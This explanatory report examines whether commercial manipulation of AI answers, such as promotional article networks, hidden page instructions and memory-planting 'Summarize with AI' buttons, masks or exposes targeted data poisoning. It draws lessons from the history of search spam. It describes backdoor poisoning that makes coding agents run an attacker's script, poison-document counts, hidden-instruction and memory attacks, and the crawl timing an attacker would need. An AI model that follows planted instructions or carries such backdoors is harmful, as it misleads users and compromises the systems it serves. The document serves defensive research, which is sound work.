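# Does commercial manipulation of AI answers hide or reveal targeted data poisoning?

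## What are the two kinds of manipulation, and how could one affect the other?

Language models learn from text that strangers wrote, and assistants built on them read more of it when they search the web, so outsiders have some influence over their answers. Companies use this influence to get their products recommended, by publishing articles or hiding instructions where an assistant will read them. Security researchers have shown in the laboratory that an attacker can also add a small amount of text to a model's training data and give the model a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. It is an open question whether the marketing exposes weak points in time for someone to fix them, or makes this rarer and more dangerous attack easier to miss.

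*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mapped a network of accounts that publish promotional articles for paying clients on Chinese content platforms. One client was a bicycle brand, which 188 of these accounts named in 1,185 articles between June 2024 and September 2026. Most of the articles were rankings, such as a supposedly traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the client as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin, the assistant of the search company Baidu, to rank road-bike brands, it gave that hierarchy in two of three runs, and 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. The researchers observed an overlap but ran no experiment, so they do not claim that the articles caused Wenxin's answer, though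 people asking about road bikes could plainly see the slogan.

Suppose an attacker wants to break into one company's computers. She publishes change logs, forum answers and operating instructions, each mentioning in passing that when a file path contains the company's name, the correct step is to download and run a certain script. A developer trains a model on web data that includes these pages, then uses clean data to turn it into a coding agent. Months later, an engineer at the company asks the agent for help with a folder, and it runs the attacker's script, while users elsewhere notice nothing.

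Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a small version of this hypothetical case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using invented file paths. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the prompts containing such a path. The poisoned models never wrote it on a standard set of ordinary command-line requests, and they scored about as well as clean models on general benchmarks.

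The marketer reaches an audience by repetition, and every article has to name the client, which is how Tang and colleagues found the network. The attacker needs only one behaviour at one target, and both volume and visibility make her less likely to succeed.

### What the words mean

Commercial manipulation means planting or shaping content so that AI systems favour a product or company, without telling the user. Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is a wider term for writing and placing web content so that AI answers retrieve, cite or name it. A firm that adds test results to its product page is doing GEO whether the results are real or invented. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, argue that benign and malicious practitioners both seek visibility and differ in whether they keep to the truth. The survey *Optimizing Visibility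 in Generative Engines* (2026) adds that helpful rewrites and hidden instructions both work by altering the text the engine reads. Tang and colleagues draw the line at disclosure instead, following the Chinese rule that advertising must be identifiable. Under that rule, an unlabelled promotional article is covert advertising even if it is accurate.

The term "poisoning" causes more confusion. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reserves "data poisoning" for attacks in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Targeted poisoning means planting data to give a model a specific behaviour the attacker has chosen. Chinese regulators also apply "AI data poisoning" to malicious GEO, although much of that works through web search and doesn't need to affect a model's training. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo, who leads an AI centre at the China Academy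 of Information and Communications Technology, recommends first asking whether the problem arose while the model was learning or while it was fetching material to answer with. The two kinds of problem need completely different repairs.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. This rate depends considerably on the trigger and on how successes are counted. The 92.7% above allows 32 tries per prompt. A model of the same size reached 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare characters.

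The poison rate is the planted share of the training set. Hu and colleagues used a rate of 0.1% in a corpus of 100 billion tokens (word fragments), or 100 million planted tokens. The rate is different from the number of planted documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough at every model size they tried, so the rate an attacker needed fell as the training sets grew.

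Some planted behaviours need no trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained some models on planted dialogues that always preferred one product to another, such as HP printers to Epson printers. The bias outlasted the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and it appeared for anyone who asked about the products. Other models in the study learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, and did so on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from a clean model's.

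An auditor can find the printer bias by asking about printers, but she then has to decide whether someone planted it or reviewers just like HP. To find the gibberish by testing, she needs the trigger or extraordinary luck. A false answer to a question that almost nobody asks falls in between, though it is nearly as well hidden as a backdoor.

### Where outside text gets in

The pretraining corpus is the large body of mostly web text on which developers first train a model. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to add text to it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could time Wikipedia edits to appear in the periodic snapshots that training sets use. That work conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition this way. NIST describes another method, which exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses. An attacker can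 buy a listed domain and replace its content.

The effects of poisoned data can last as long as the model does and can carry over into products that other firms build on it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, while the one that Hu and colleagues planted survived a full pipeline of clean training. Taking down the web page doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The developer must find the documents and retrain without them, or try an approximate "unlearning" method, which adjusts the model to remove their influence. NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large corpus "may be very difficult".

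Far fewer people can write to fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples that teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They include the developer's staff and contractors, as well as the crowdworkers and open-source contributors whom *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as a weak point. Souly and colleagues suggest that attackers could infiltrate a contractor, but acknowledge that how practical this is has been less well studied. A backdoor planted in fine-tuning data can also survive later safety training. Repair should be easier than for pretraining, because the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat the tuning without the suspect examples. Marketers have no obvious way to add to this data, so we can probably learn the least from their activity here.

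Retrieval means fetching web pages or documents when a model answers a question and giving them to the model to read. It takes very little to publish something a model might retrieve. The median account in the bicycle network had 9 followers on the video platform Bilibili. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a finding that around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions go to user-posted content. Manipulation through retrieval can also work quickly. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain put a page on his own website ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, and told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours.

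The effect lasts while the page stays up and the engine keeps selecting it. To undo it, a platform can delete the page or an engine's operator can stop treating the account as a reliable source. Neither requires retraining a model. Copies make this harder in practice. Tang and colleagues found 1,394 cases of a Bilibili article reappearing under the same title on Baidu's publishing platform, about half of them within an hour.

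The newest route for manipulation is the assistant's stored memory. Many assistants now save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations, and any document or link the assistant processes may be able to add a note. Microsoft found 31 companies doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the reader's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary that also asked it to remember the company as a trusted source. Without memory, as *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains, an attack ends with the request that carried it, but a stored note can affect any later conversation in which the assistant retrieves it. Storage also gives defenders a second chance to catch the attack, since software can check a note both when the assistant saves it and when it reads it back.

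Users can delete a suspicious note in their settings, if they think to look. Deleting it may not be enough for agents, because they also write notes about their own work. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents a single planted text and followed it through later tasks under five memory systems, and all five were susceptible. An agent that acts on a planted instruction can save a record of doing so, which may keep the instruction in memory after the original note is deleted.

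The documented marketing mostly reaches models through retrieval and memory, while the backdoor experiments use training data. But an article written for retrieval is also on the open web, where the next crawl for a pretraining corpus can collect it. Lian calls one result "synthetic consensus", in which later models retrieve, cite and train on machine-written promotion until it looks like agreement among many independent sources.

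### Warning or cover

The warning hypothesis is the view that commercial manipulation reveals weaknesses early and leads to defences that also stop targeted attacks. It looks most plausible for attacks on an assistant's memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) presents a reusable template that makes an assistant store a false note about its user, with the content of the note left blank. An advertiser could fill in a preference for a brand of drink, while a thief could fill in that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. A fix that stops the template would stop both uses. The hypothesis is false if the fixes work only on promotional content, or if defenders would have learned of the weaknesses just as early from research papers.

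The cover hypothesis is that commercial manipulation makes targeted attacks harder to notice, investigate or attribute. It is false if the amount of marketing doesn't change the share of targeted attacks that defenders catch, the effort it takes, or how often they identify the attacker. Both hypotheses compare the same attack with and without the marketing. They can both be true, at different entry points. If both are false, the marketing is a nuisance but has no bearing on backdoors.

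Commercial manipulation could affect targeted poisoning in four ways. One is through the model itself, since the effects of text planted by many parties in the same training set might weaken each other or add up. Souly et al. and Zhang et al. planted one attack per model, so their success rates are for an attacker with no others in the training data.

Commercial documents could also hide targeted ones by outnumbering them among the documents a filter flags. If a filter flags $c$ commercial documents and $t$ targeted ones, a reviewer who opens a flagged document at random has a $t/(t+c)$ chance of finding a targeted one. If it flagged all 466,357 promotional articles that Tang and colleagues attribute to the network they studied, plus 250 backdoor documents, the reviewer would open nearly 1,900 documents on average for each backdoor document found. This assumes that the filter flags both kinds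 together, which it might not, because the backdoor documents of Hu and colleagues look like software notes and advertise nothing.

Commercial manipulation also prompts companies to add defences. Microsoft has added protections to its Copilot assistant and says that some of the reported behaviours no longer work. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google clarified its policies on 15 May 2026 to count attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search as spam. But publicity about manipulation also reaches would-be attackers. Three months after a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast showed assistants recommending a wristband that did not exist, Beijing Youth Daily reported that the trade in manipulating AI answers had continued and that more people knew about it.

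The last route is through shared suppliers. An agency with thousands of accounts can publish for a government as easily as for a bicycle maker, and it is already hard to tell who is responsible in the commercial chain. Beijing Youth Daily describes the brand blaming the agency, the agency saying it only optimized some content, and the platform saying it only crawled what was already online.

| Route | Evidence for warning | Evidence for cover |
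| --- | --- | --- |
| Interference inside the model | A backdoor's attack success rate falls when the training set also contains commercial text | The rate rises, or commercial biases make the backdoor's symptoms look like ordinary noise |
| Arithmetic of detection | Detectors trained on marketing catch more backdoor documents for the same number of false alarms | With a fixed budget, reviewers find fewer backdoor documents as the marketing grows |
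| Defences built in response | A defence against marketing, applied unchanged, lowers a backdoor's attack success rate | The defence removes the marketing, leaves the backdoor, and convinces developers that their data is clean |
| Suppliers shared with states | Investigators mapping a commercial network come upon a state client they had missed | A state publishes through commercial accounts, and investigators stop at the agency |

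Interference doesn't fit neatly into either hiding or revealing poisoning, because marketing that happens to weaken a backdoor doesn't alert anyone to it. It still helps defenders. Researchers can test the first three routes by training models and filters on data mixtures they control. To find shared suppliers, they need account records, payment records or leaked contracts. A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that suppliers aren't shared.

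## Did fighting search spam protect search engines from worse attacks?

Search engines have dealt with commercial manipulation since the 1990s, and criminals later used the same methods to spread malware. This history is the closest thing to a test of the warning and cover hypotheses, though there is no spam-free web for comparison.

*Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines web spamming as actions meant to mislead search engines into ranking pages higher than they deserve. The usual motive is money. According to *Topical TrustRank*, a paper on spam defences, most searchers look only at the first ten or so results, and more visits can bring a commercial site more profit.

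### What spammers exploited

Early search engines ranked a page largely by how well its words matched the query. Spammers responded with keyword stuffing, filling a page with popular search terms, even ones unrelated to its content.

Google's PageRank algorithm made this less useful by counting links as well. It treats a link as a recommendation, which counts for more if it comes from a page that many others recommend. In a link farm, a spammer fakes these recommendations by setting up hundreds of pages that link to one another and to the page being promoted. A private blog network is better disguised. Its owner runs blogs that look independent, often on expired domains that other sites still link to, and so also exploits the reputation of the domains' previous owners. Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues, who studied this trade, note that little is known about how commercial engines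 rank pages, but people strongly suspect that incoming links matter, and spammers act on the same suspicion.

Cloaking means showing one page to the search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages) and a different page to people. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* explains that a site can recognise a crawler by its network address or by the name the crawler sends with its requests. Cloaking works because the engine ranks the version its crawler received.

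Spammers can also break into a site that already has a good reputation instead of building one themselves. Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, in *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (2011), describe how attackers combine this with cloaking. Someone searches for "cialis without prescription" and clicks on a university page. The hacked server reads the "referrer", a field in which the browser reports where the visitor came from, and sends anyone arriving from a drug search to an online pharmacy. A crawler gets the university's text plus many links to sites the attacker is promoting. The university's administrator, who types in the address, sees the normal page and has no reason to suspect a problem.

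### How the engines responded

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004), started from the fact that human experts can recognise spam but cost too much to check the whole web. In their method an expert approves a small set of seed pages, and an algorithm spreads trust outward from them along links. The trust scores $t$ satisfy

$$t = \alpha T t + (1-\alpha)\,d$$

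Here $d$ divides the starting trust among the seeds, and $T$ splits each page's trust equally among the pages it links to. The number $\alpha$, typically 0.85, makes trust shrink with each link.

Suppose the expert approves one university page, and we scale the scores so that its trust is 1. It links to a library and a journal, which get 0.85/2 = 0.425 each. The library links only to a licensed pharmacy, which gets 0.85 × 0.425, or about 0.36. A spammer has 1,000 pages that all link to a pill shop. If the engine only counted links, the shop would outscore the pharmacy by 1,000 to 1. Under TrustRank the shop gets zero, because no chain of links leads from the university to any of the spammer's pages.

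Now the spammer hacks the library's page and adds one link to the shop. The page's trust is split between the shop and the pharmacy, which get about 0.18 each. That one link raises the shop's score more than the entire farm does. TrustRank also gives zero to honest pages that no seed leads to, and such pages are presumably more common on obscure subjects.

According to the paper's abstract, which Search Engine Watch reprinted, a seed set of fewer than 200 sites let the inventors filter out spam from a significant fraction of the web.

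Link-spam detection starts from the suspicious pages instead. Pages in a link farm link to one another more densely and regularly than ordinary pages do. A search engine can search for such groups and ignore or discount their internal links before computing the ranking. Sudden changes are also a warning sign, such as a bakery's site suddenly linking to dozens of strangers' pages about the same news story, even if each page looks harmless.

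Google's Panda update of February 2011 demoted low-quality sites, many of which existed to earn advertising money from cheaply written text. The Penguin update of April 2012 demoted sites that used keyword stuffing and link schemes. Commercial abuse was the main reason for both updates, as it was for TrustRank.

Google did not create Safe Browsing, its service that lists sites leading to malware or phishing, to fight search spam. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) explains that from 2008 Google put a warning on results for these sites and a full-page barrier in front of the sites themselves. When Google began labelling hacked sites more generally in 2010, it added the label but no barrier. Google therefore had a separate, stricter defence against the more dangerous attack.

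### How long campaigns lasted, and what hurt them

In the 2011 study, Leontiadis and colleagues sent 218 drug-related queries to Google every day for nine months, collected the top 64 results for each, and followed any redirects. About a third of the results were hacked sites set up to send visitors to pharmacies. The median infection lasted 47 days overall, 153 days on sites with a PageRank of 7 or more, and 17 days on sites with the lowest PageRank, 0. University and college sites ending in .edu made up 6% of the hacked sites but 35% of the total impact when the researchers weighted each appearance by its position in the results. Like the library example, this suggests that attackers gain more from hacking reputable sites when a search engine relies on reputation.

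Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014), in *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, extended the measurements to September 2013 and more than 5 million results. The share of results that redirected rose from around 30% in late 2010 to nearly 60% in late 2012 and then fell. Redirects were the largest category even for innocent queries such as "prozac side effects". Over the whole period, the median infection lasted 19 days, but 8% lasted more than a year.

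In *Juice* (2013), Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a single search spam botnet called GR. After about 40 attempts, they found the owner of a hacked site who would send them the spammer's code, and they used it to join the network. GR was surprisingly small, averaging 695 active hacked sites. Its operator had these sites build pages about whatever people were searching for that day and link to one another. Over ten days in April 2011, GR accounted for 58% of the cloaked results that the researchers' crawler found on trending searches. It could fill the results for a search term within 24 hours, while Google took more than 48 hours to start reacting. The researchers told nearly 70 site owners that their sites were infected, and seven cleaned them up.

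Wang, Der and colleagues studied counterfeit luxury goods by checking the top 100 results for 1,600 search terms daily for eight months. They traced more than half of 2.8 million poisoned results to 52 campaigns. To estimate sales, they placed test orders at the shops, because if a shop numbers its orders consecutively, the order numbers from two tests can be used to calculate how many orders came in between.

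Together the studies cover six attempts to stop the spammers:

| Intervention | Measured effect | What the spammers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panda, February 2011 (Leontiadis and colleagues) | Redirecting results fell by 2.3% | Recovered, with an increase of 15.5% between April and June |
| Google removes search terms from the referrer, October 2011 to March 2012 (Leontiadis and colleagues) | None visible; redirecting results rose by 9.9% | Adapted, after Google had announced the change well in advance |
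| Faster cleaning of hacked sites, 2010 to 2013 (Leontiadis and colleagues) | Median infection fell from about 30 days to 15 | Hacked more sites, from about 1 per 100 results to nearly 4 at the peak |
| "Hacked" labels, 2013 to 2014 (Wang, Der and colleagues) | Labels on 2.5% of poisoned results, 13 to 32 days after they appeared | Mostly carried on selling |
| Courts seize shops' domains, 2013 to 2014 (Wang, Der and colleagues) | 3.9% of the shops observed | Moved 187 of 290 seized shops to new domains, typically within one or two weeks |
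| Action against the fake antivirus trade, mid-2011 (Wang, Savage and Voelker) | GR nearly stopped redirecting visitors | Tried other scams, never at the earlier level |

Penguin is missing because none of these researchers measured its effect. Redirects kept increasing for months after Penguin, but Leontiadis and colleagues had improved their crawler that April to recognise more kinds of redirect, so the increase is weak evidence of whether Penguin worked.

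Fake antivirus software, which pretends to find viruses on a computer and charges for removing them, was GR's best source of income. After the FBI disrupted the trade, the operator still had the hacked sites and could get them into Google's results, but had much less to gain from doing so. This is only one botnet, and the timing could be coincidental, but the operator's later attempts to earn money from pirated software and pay-per-click advertising suggest that the problem was lost income.

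Demoting spam might work if an engine does it thoroughly. In December 2013, one campaign selling counterfeit goods lost most of its places in the top 100, about half of its remaining results carried the "hacked" label, and its orders dropped. Its shops then stopped processing orders. Wang, Der and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google was responsible or the spammers had stopped trying. Another campaign had almost nothing in the top ten for most of March 2014, but it still had hundreds of results further down and kept selling at the same rate.

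### What got through

Spam defences did not keep malware out of search results. Blue Coat, which sold web security products, traced 39% of malware infections in mid-2011 to poisoned search results, and nearly 41% six months later (Redmond Magazine, *Search Engine Poisoning*, 2012). *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) reported at least one malicious link among the top results for 36% of the Google and Bing searches sampled. TrustRank, a spam defence, was about seven years old by then. The numbers might have been higher without any spam defences, but nobody can measure by how much.

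Malware reached users through the same techniques as the advertising, and sometimes through the same page. For much of 2011, GR sent Windows users to fake antivirus software and Mac and Linux users to pay-per-click advertising. An investigator who checked one of its pages on a Mac would have seen ordinary junk advertising and could easily have dismissed it as a nuisance. This is among the most direct examples of the cover hypothesis from the search era.

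The GR case also gives some support to the warning hypothesis. Research on spam helped expose this malware operation, but only because the operation behaved like spam. GR needed many pages and many links to rank, and both led researchers to it. Wang, Savage and Voelker first found its hacked sites by searching for odd combinations of its target terms, such as "herman cain" and "cantaloupe", which hardly any other page contained. They then followed the links from one site to the next. Part of their evidence came from a crawler they had built earlier to study cloaking in general.

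Lists of bad sites compiled for one purpose worked poorly for another. In 2011, Leontiadis and colleagues checked the hacked sites in their study against Google's malware list, a list of email spammers and a commercial list of scams, and 95% were on none of them. About two thirds of the pharmacies those sites led to were on at least one. The hacked sites only forwarded visitors, so a list of sites that host malware would not necessarily include them. A defender who relied on such lists would have blocked many of the pharmacies but few of the hacked sites that led to them.

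It's unclear how often different trades shared suppliers. GR served several kinds of scam, but Leontiadis and colleagues found little overlap when they compared the drug trade with watches, software, gambling and other markets. Out of 14,770 hacked sites that promoted drugs and 3,975 that promoted other goods, only 167 did both. The trades shared slightly more of the intermediate sites that passed visitors along. Attackers on the same machine could also interfere with each other. In September 2011, GR's operator added a routine that removed other people's malware from the hacked sites.

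Political manipulation raises a different problem. AIRWeb, an early workshop on search engine manipulation, already had "link-bombing" on its programme. In a link bomb, many people link the same phrase to a page of their choice. In the best-known case, bloggers linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography until it became Google's first result for the phrase. Google took a few years to introduce a fix. A link bomb is closer to a targeted attack than to advertising, since it changes one answer to one query. Its links also come from real people with real sites, so there is no link farm to detect.

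A state news outlet may not need even that. It publishes under its own name on an established domain, and other sites link to it for ordinary reasons. Its reputation is real, and engineers built spam defences to find faked ones. It is most likely to rank well in a data void, a topic with little reliable text, because few other pages compete with it there.

The four studies above did not count propaganda, but the 2011 drug queries hint at how spam fares on neglected topics. For queries with fewer than 100 searches a month, Leontiadis and colleagues collected an average of 355 blog and forum spam pages per query, compared with 105 for the most popular queries. Crude spam did better where there was less competition. Legitimate health pages were also more common on the rare queries, at 13 per query compared with 6.

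### What carries over to AI systems

An assistant that searches the web relies on a search engine's ranking, so it benefits from twenty years of work on spam and is exposed to whatever that work missed. The standard test for cloaking is to fetch a page once as a crawler and once as an ordinary visitor, then compare the two. The same test should work well for finding pages that show an AI system text that people don't see. But spammers have already found one way around it. Wang, Der and colleagues describe pages that send crawlers and people the same code, which then runs in the visitor's browser and covers the innocent text with a shop selling counterfeit goods. To detect this, the tester has to run each page in a full browser, which takes much more computing.

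Trust spread along links is less useful when the promotion sits on a large platform. A search engine may reasonably trust Bilibili as a site, but the site's reputation is not evidence that any one account is trustworthy. Tang and colleagues point out that earlier search spammers built domains and links, whereas the network they studied runs accounts. Ordinary commerce also made up 96% of that network's articles for lesser-known clients, compared with at most a fifth of the promoted content in earlier studies of Chinese search spam. A filter trained to detect gambling and unlicensed pharmacies would probably miss promotions for ordinary products such as road bikes.

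The user of an AI assistant also has less information for judging what to trust. A cautious person looking at ten search results can skip the university page that offers Cialis. Wen and colleagues argue that an assistant's single combined answer is harder to contest, and small changes in what it retrieves can change the whole answer.

Cutting off payments might work against agencies that sell AI recommendations, since they have paying clients. It would do nothing about an attacker who plants a backdoor to get into one company's computers, because she has no sales for a bank to process. The intervention that seems to have hurt GR most is therefore the least likely to help against targeted poisoning.

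The largest difference is how long a mistake lasts. Google can demote a page tomorrow, but a model that has already trained on it keeps what it learned. Suppose a developer's crawler visits every page once, at a random moment in a 30-day period. A planted page that stays up for 19 days, the median in the pharmacy study, has a 19/30, or 63%, chance of being crawled. If defenders removed such pages within two days, the chance would fall to about 7%.

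That would be a big improvement, but an attacker could make up for it by planting more pages. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. To get that many into the crawl, she would need to plant about 400 pages in the first case and 3,750 in the second, assuming the developer filters out none of them. The pharmacy spammers responded to faster cleaning by hacking more sites. Planting thousands of pages would make the attacker easier to find, as it did for GR, but defenders would have to find her before the crawl.

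## How much do companies manipulate AI answers?

Nobody knows how much companies manipulate AI answers, because agencies keep their client lists private and a recommendation reads the same whether or not someone paid for the pages behind it. The evidence consists of one network that researchers have mapped in detail, Microsoft's count of attempts to manipulate assistants' memories, and experiments in which people planted false claims and checked which assistants repeated them.

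Researchers showed that this manipulation was possible before anyone measured its commercial use. In 2024 Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" and found that adding citations to a page ranked fifth in search results could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 115%. That year, Kumar and Lakkaraju moved products up a model's rankings, though they needed access to the model's internals. Pfrommer and colleagues also got conversational search engines to promote web pages by planting instructions in the pages.

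In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) advertised invented cameras on their own website, hid an instruction to the model in tiny white text, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between the invented cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon. The hidden text raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the rate for the real ones. But the researchers had to tell Copilot to search their website, because their pages would never have ranked high enough to turn up otherwise. The experiment therefore didn't test whether they could get their pages into search results, which is the service agencies charge for.

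In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found 13 companies advertising that service, one of which claimed more than 800 clients. English-language providers charged $29 to $2,500 a month. The researchers paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote an imaging technique they had made up. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, and an hour later Doubao, the assistant of TikTok's owner ByteDance, cited one of them and repeated its invented details. This was one purchase, on a subject with no competing pages, so it is weak evidence of how often such services succeed.

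### One network, traced from two articles

Tang and colleagues also started by buying two articles about a fictitious company from an agency. Two accounts published them, one on Bilibili and one on 360kuai, a news platform run by the search company Qihoo 360. These are the only articles in the study that the researchers know were paid for.

The researchers found the rest of the accounts by following client names, because ordinary writers seldom post about the same obscure brand from several accounts on one day. A language model picked likely client names out of each account's headlines. The researchers kept names that were specific and rare in ordinary writing, then searched Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao (Baidu's publishing platform) for other accounts with the same names in their headlines.

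The researchers counted an account as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and met at least one of three conditions: it promoted several clients, shared a copied headline with another account promoting the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. Each new account supplied more client names, and the researchers repeated the search until it turned up few new accounts, ending with 3,755. They collected articles from about half of these accounts and excluded genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 accounts and 466,357 promotional articles.

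The second number is a fairly loose inference. Only 11% of the articles name an identified client in the headline. The researchers classified the others by the headline's format, the account's history, or with software trained on a language model's judgements. A person who checked 153 of the labels agreed with 89% of them, but the agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.52, where 1 is perfect).

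According to a human annotator, 92.3% of the sampled accounts that the rule accepted belonged to the network, but this check is weaker than it looks. Only 7 of the 72 accounts in the sample were ordinary ones, and the rule wrongly accepted 5 of them. Accepting all 72 would have scored 90%. The researchers also estimate that they found only about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that a search by client name could reach. The true number of promotional articles could therefore be higher or lower.

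The publishing pattern is harder to explain innocently. One Bilibili account with a news-style name and 3 followers had published 915 articles for 44 clients since March 2024. Of the network's main Bilibili accounts, 68% had a promotional article as their first post. One headline template, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts.

The content also changed as Chinese assistants began to search the web. Articles that rank or recommend products grew from 16% of the promotion on these accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, mostly through new accounts. The timing suggests that the agency was writing for assistants, although the researchers can't show this directly. After a television exposé in March 2026, the network moved away from rankings.

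### What reached the answers

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants the kinds of questions that the network's articles supposedly answer, such as which brand of liver pills is good. For nine of these questions, the assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could open. Accounts in the network had published 4.5% of them, or 7.2% including likely copies on other sites. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, which is an upper limit because it includes honest reviews and news.

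Baidu's Wenxin seems to account for about four fifths of the pages in the 4.5%, going by the shares for each assistant. Network accounts wrote 18% of the pages that Wenxin cited and none of those that ChatGPT or DeepSeek cited. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which Baidu owns. The other assistants mostly reached the network's articles through copies on other sites.

A citation doesn't guarantee a recommendation, so the researchers also counted how often answers named particular brands. They chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and asked eight assistants one question about each client's product category, three times. The answers named the client in 52% of cases and the leading brand in the category in 68%. With only 14 questions, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Assistants named the client in at least 79% of answers in five categories, including exam preparation,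 but in at most 17% in four others, including cat food.

Agencies sell volume, but clients that published more articles were not named more often in AI answers. The correlation between the number of articles and the naming rate was −0.26, which in such a small sample can't be distinguished from zero. In a separate test of 40 other clients, it was −0.002.

This doesn't prove the articles are useless. Every client in both tests was already advertising through the network, so neither test shows how often assistants would have named the same brand if it had never paid. Assistants named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page did, compared with 15% when none did. That gap could mean that the articles work, or that well-known brands attract both articles and recommendations. All of these results are associations. Measuring an effect would require starting or stopping a campaign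 to see whether the answers change.

The network's articles defending a stock-advice firm clearly failed to hide the firm's regulatory penalty, which 19 of 25 answers about its reliability still mentioned. The network was more successful at promoting its own trade, GEO. In 21 of 25 answers about which GEO agencies are good, the assistants named at least one that the network promotes.

### Notes in an assistant's memory

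An agency that relies on retrieval has to keep its pages appearing in search results, while inserting a note in an assistant's memory only has to work once. In the cases Microsoft reported in February 2026, companies used "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages to insert these notes.

The button is a link that opens an assistant in the reader's own account, with the company's request already filled in. The assistant treats the request as the reader's own, and may save the instruction to trust the company as one of her preferences. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks such a button and weeks later asks the assistant for advice on cloud suppliers. The finance chief's company then signs a contract worth millions with the supplier named in the saved instruction.

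Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies were real businesses, including health and financial services and one security vendor. Some prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including one advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

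These are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't estimate how many changed anyone's recommendations. It says the effects varied between assistants and over time. The count leaves out buttons on pages whose links nobody emailed, so it presumably understates how common the practice is.

Microsoft also points out that many of the websites involved have comment sections, and that an assistant with a stored note to trust a site may give more weight to strangers' comments there. An attacker could then benefit from trust that a company had planted for its own purposes. Microsoft doesn't report a case of this, but if it happened, marketing would be helping an attacker directly, which is separate from hiding her.

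### What happened when people planted false facts

Experiments with invented facts avoid the main problem in the study of the Chinese network. If nobody had written about a subject before, an assistant that repeats a made-up detail about it almost certainly got that detail from the planted page. BBC journalist Thomas Germain's hot-dog page is a simple example.

Liu and colleagues did it more systematically in April 2026. They first recorded which websites ten AI search services cited most, then opened ordinary accounts on those sites and published 27 articles about three subjects: an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on a topic that people already discussed. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers that the researchers could recognise later.

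Eight of the ten services cited articles about the invented concept within a week. Once a service had started citing them, it cited them in 62.9% of its answers on average and repeated a planted detail in 32.2%. Only three services cited the articles about the product that week, and after they started, 4.7% of their answers repeated a planted detail. Three services cited the articles about the opinion, and the corresponding figure was 3.5%. DeepSeek cited nothing. Across all answers collected that week, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated something from one, so the eight-out-of-ten result overstates what a typical user would have seen.

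Where the researchers published made a large difference. When they put matched articles about obscure places on popular and unpopular sites, the popular site always got the first result. The best of the unpopular sites needed 20 posts to get any, and a blog the researchers hosted themselves got no citations in a week after 40 posts. More posts on one popular site seemed to help. A subject with one post got 24 citations and a different subject with 20 posts got 128. None of the subjects had competing pages, which may be why volume mattered here but not for the clients of the Chinese network.

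Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) got better results from single pages in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, which nearly always included its content as well as its link. The rate rose to 42.3% when they excluded pages on new domains that they had not submitted to search engines. A search engine can only return pages it has indexed, which probably explains why Germain's website worked and Liu and colleagues' blog did not.

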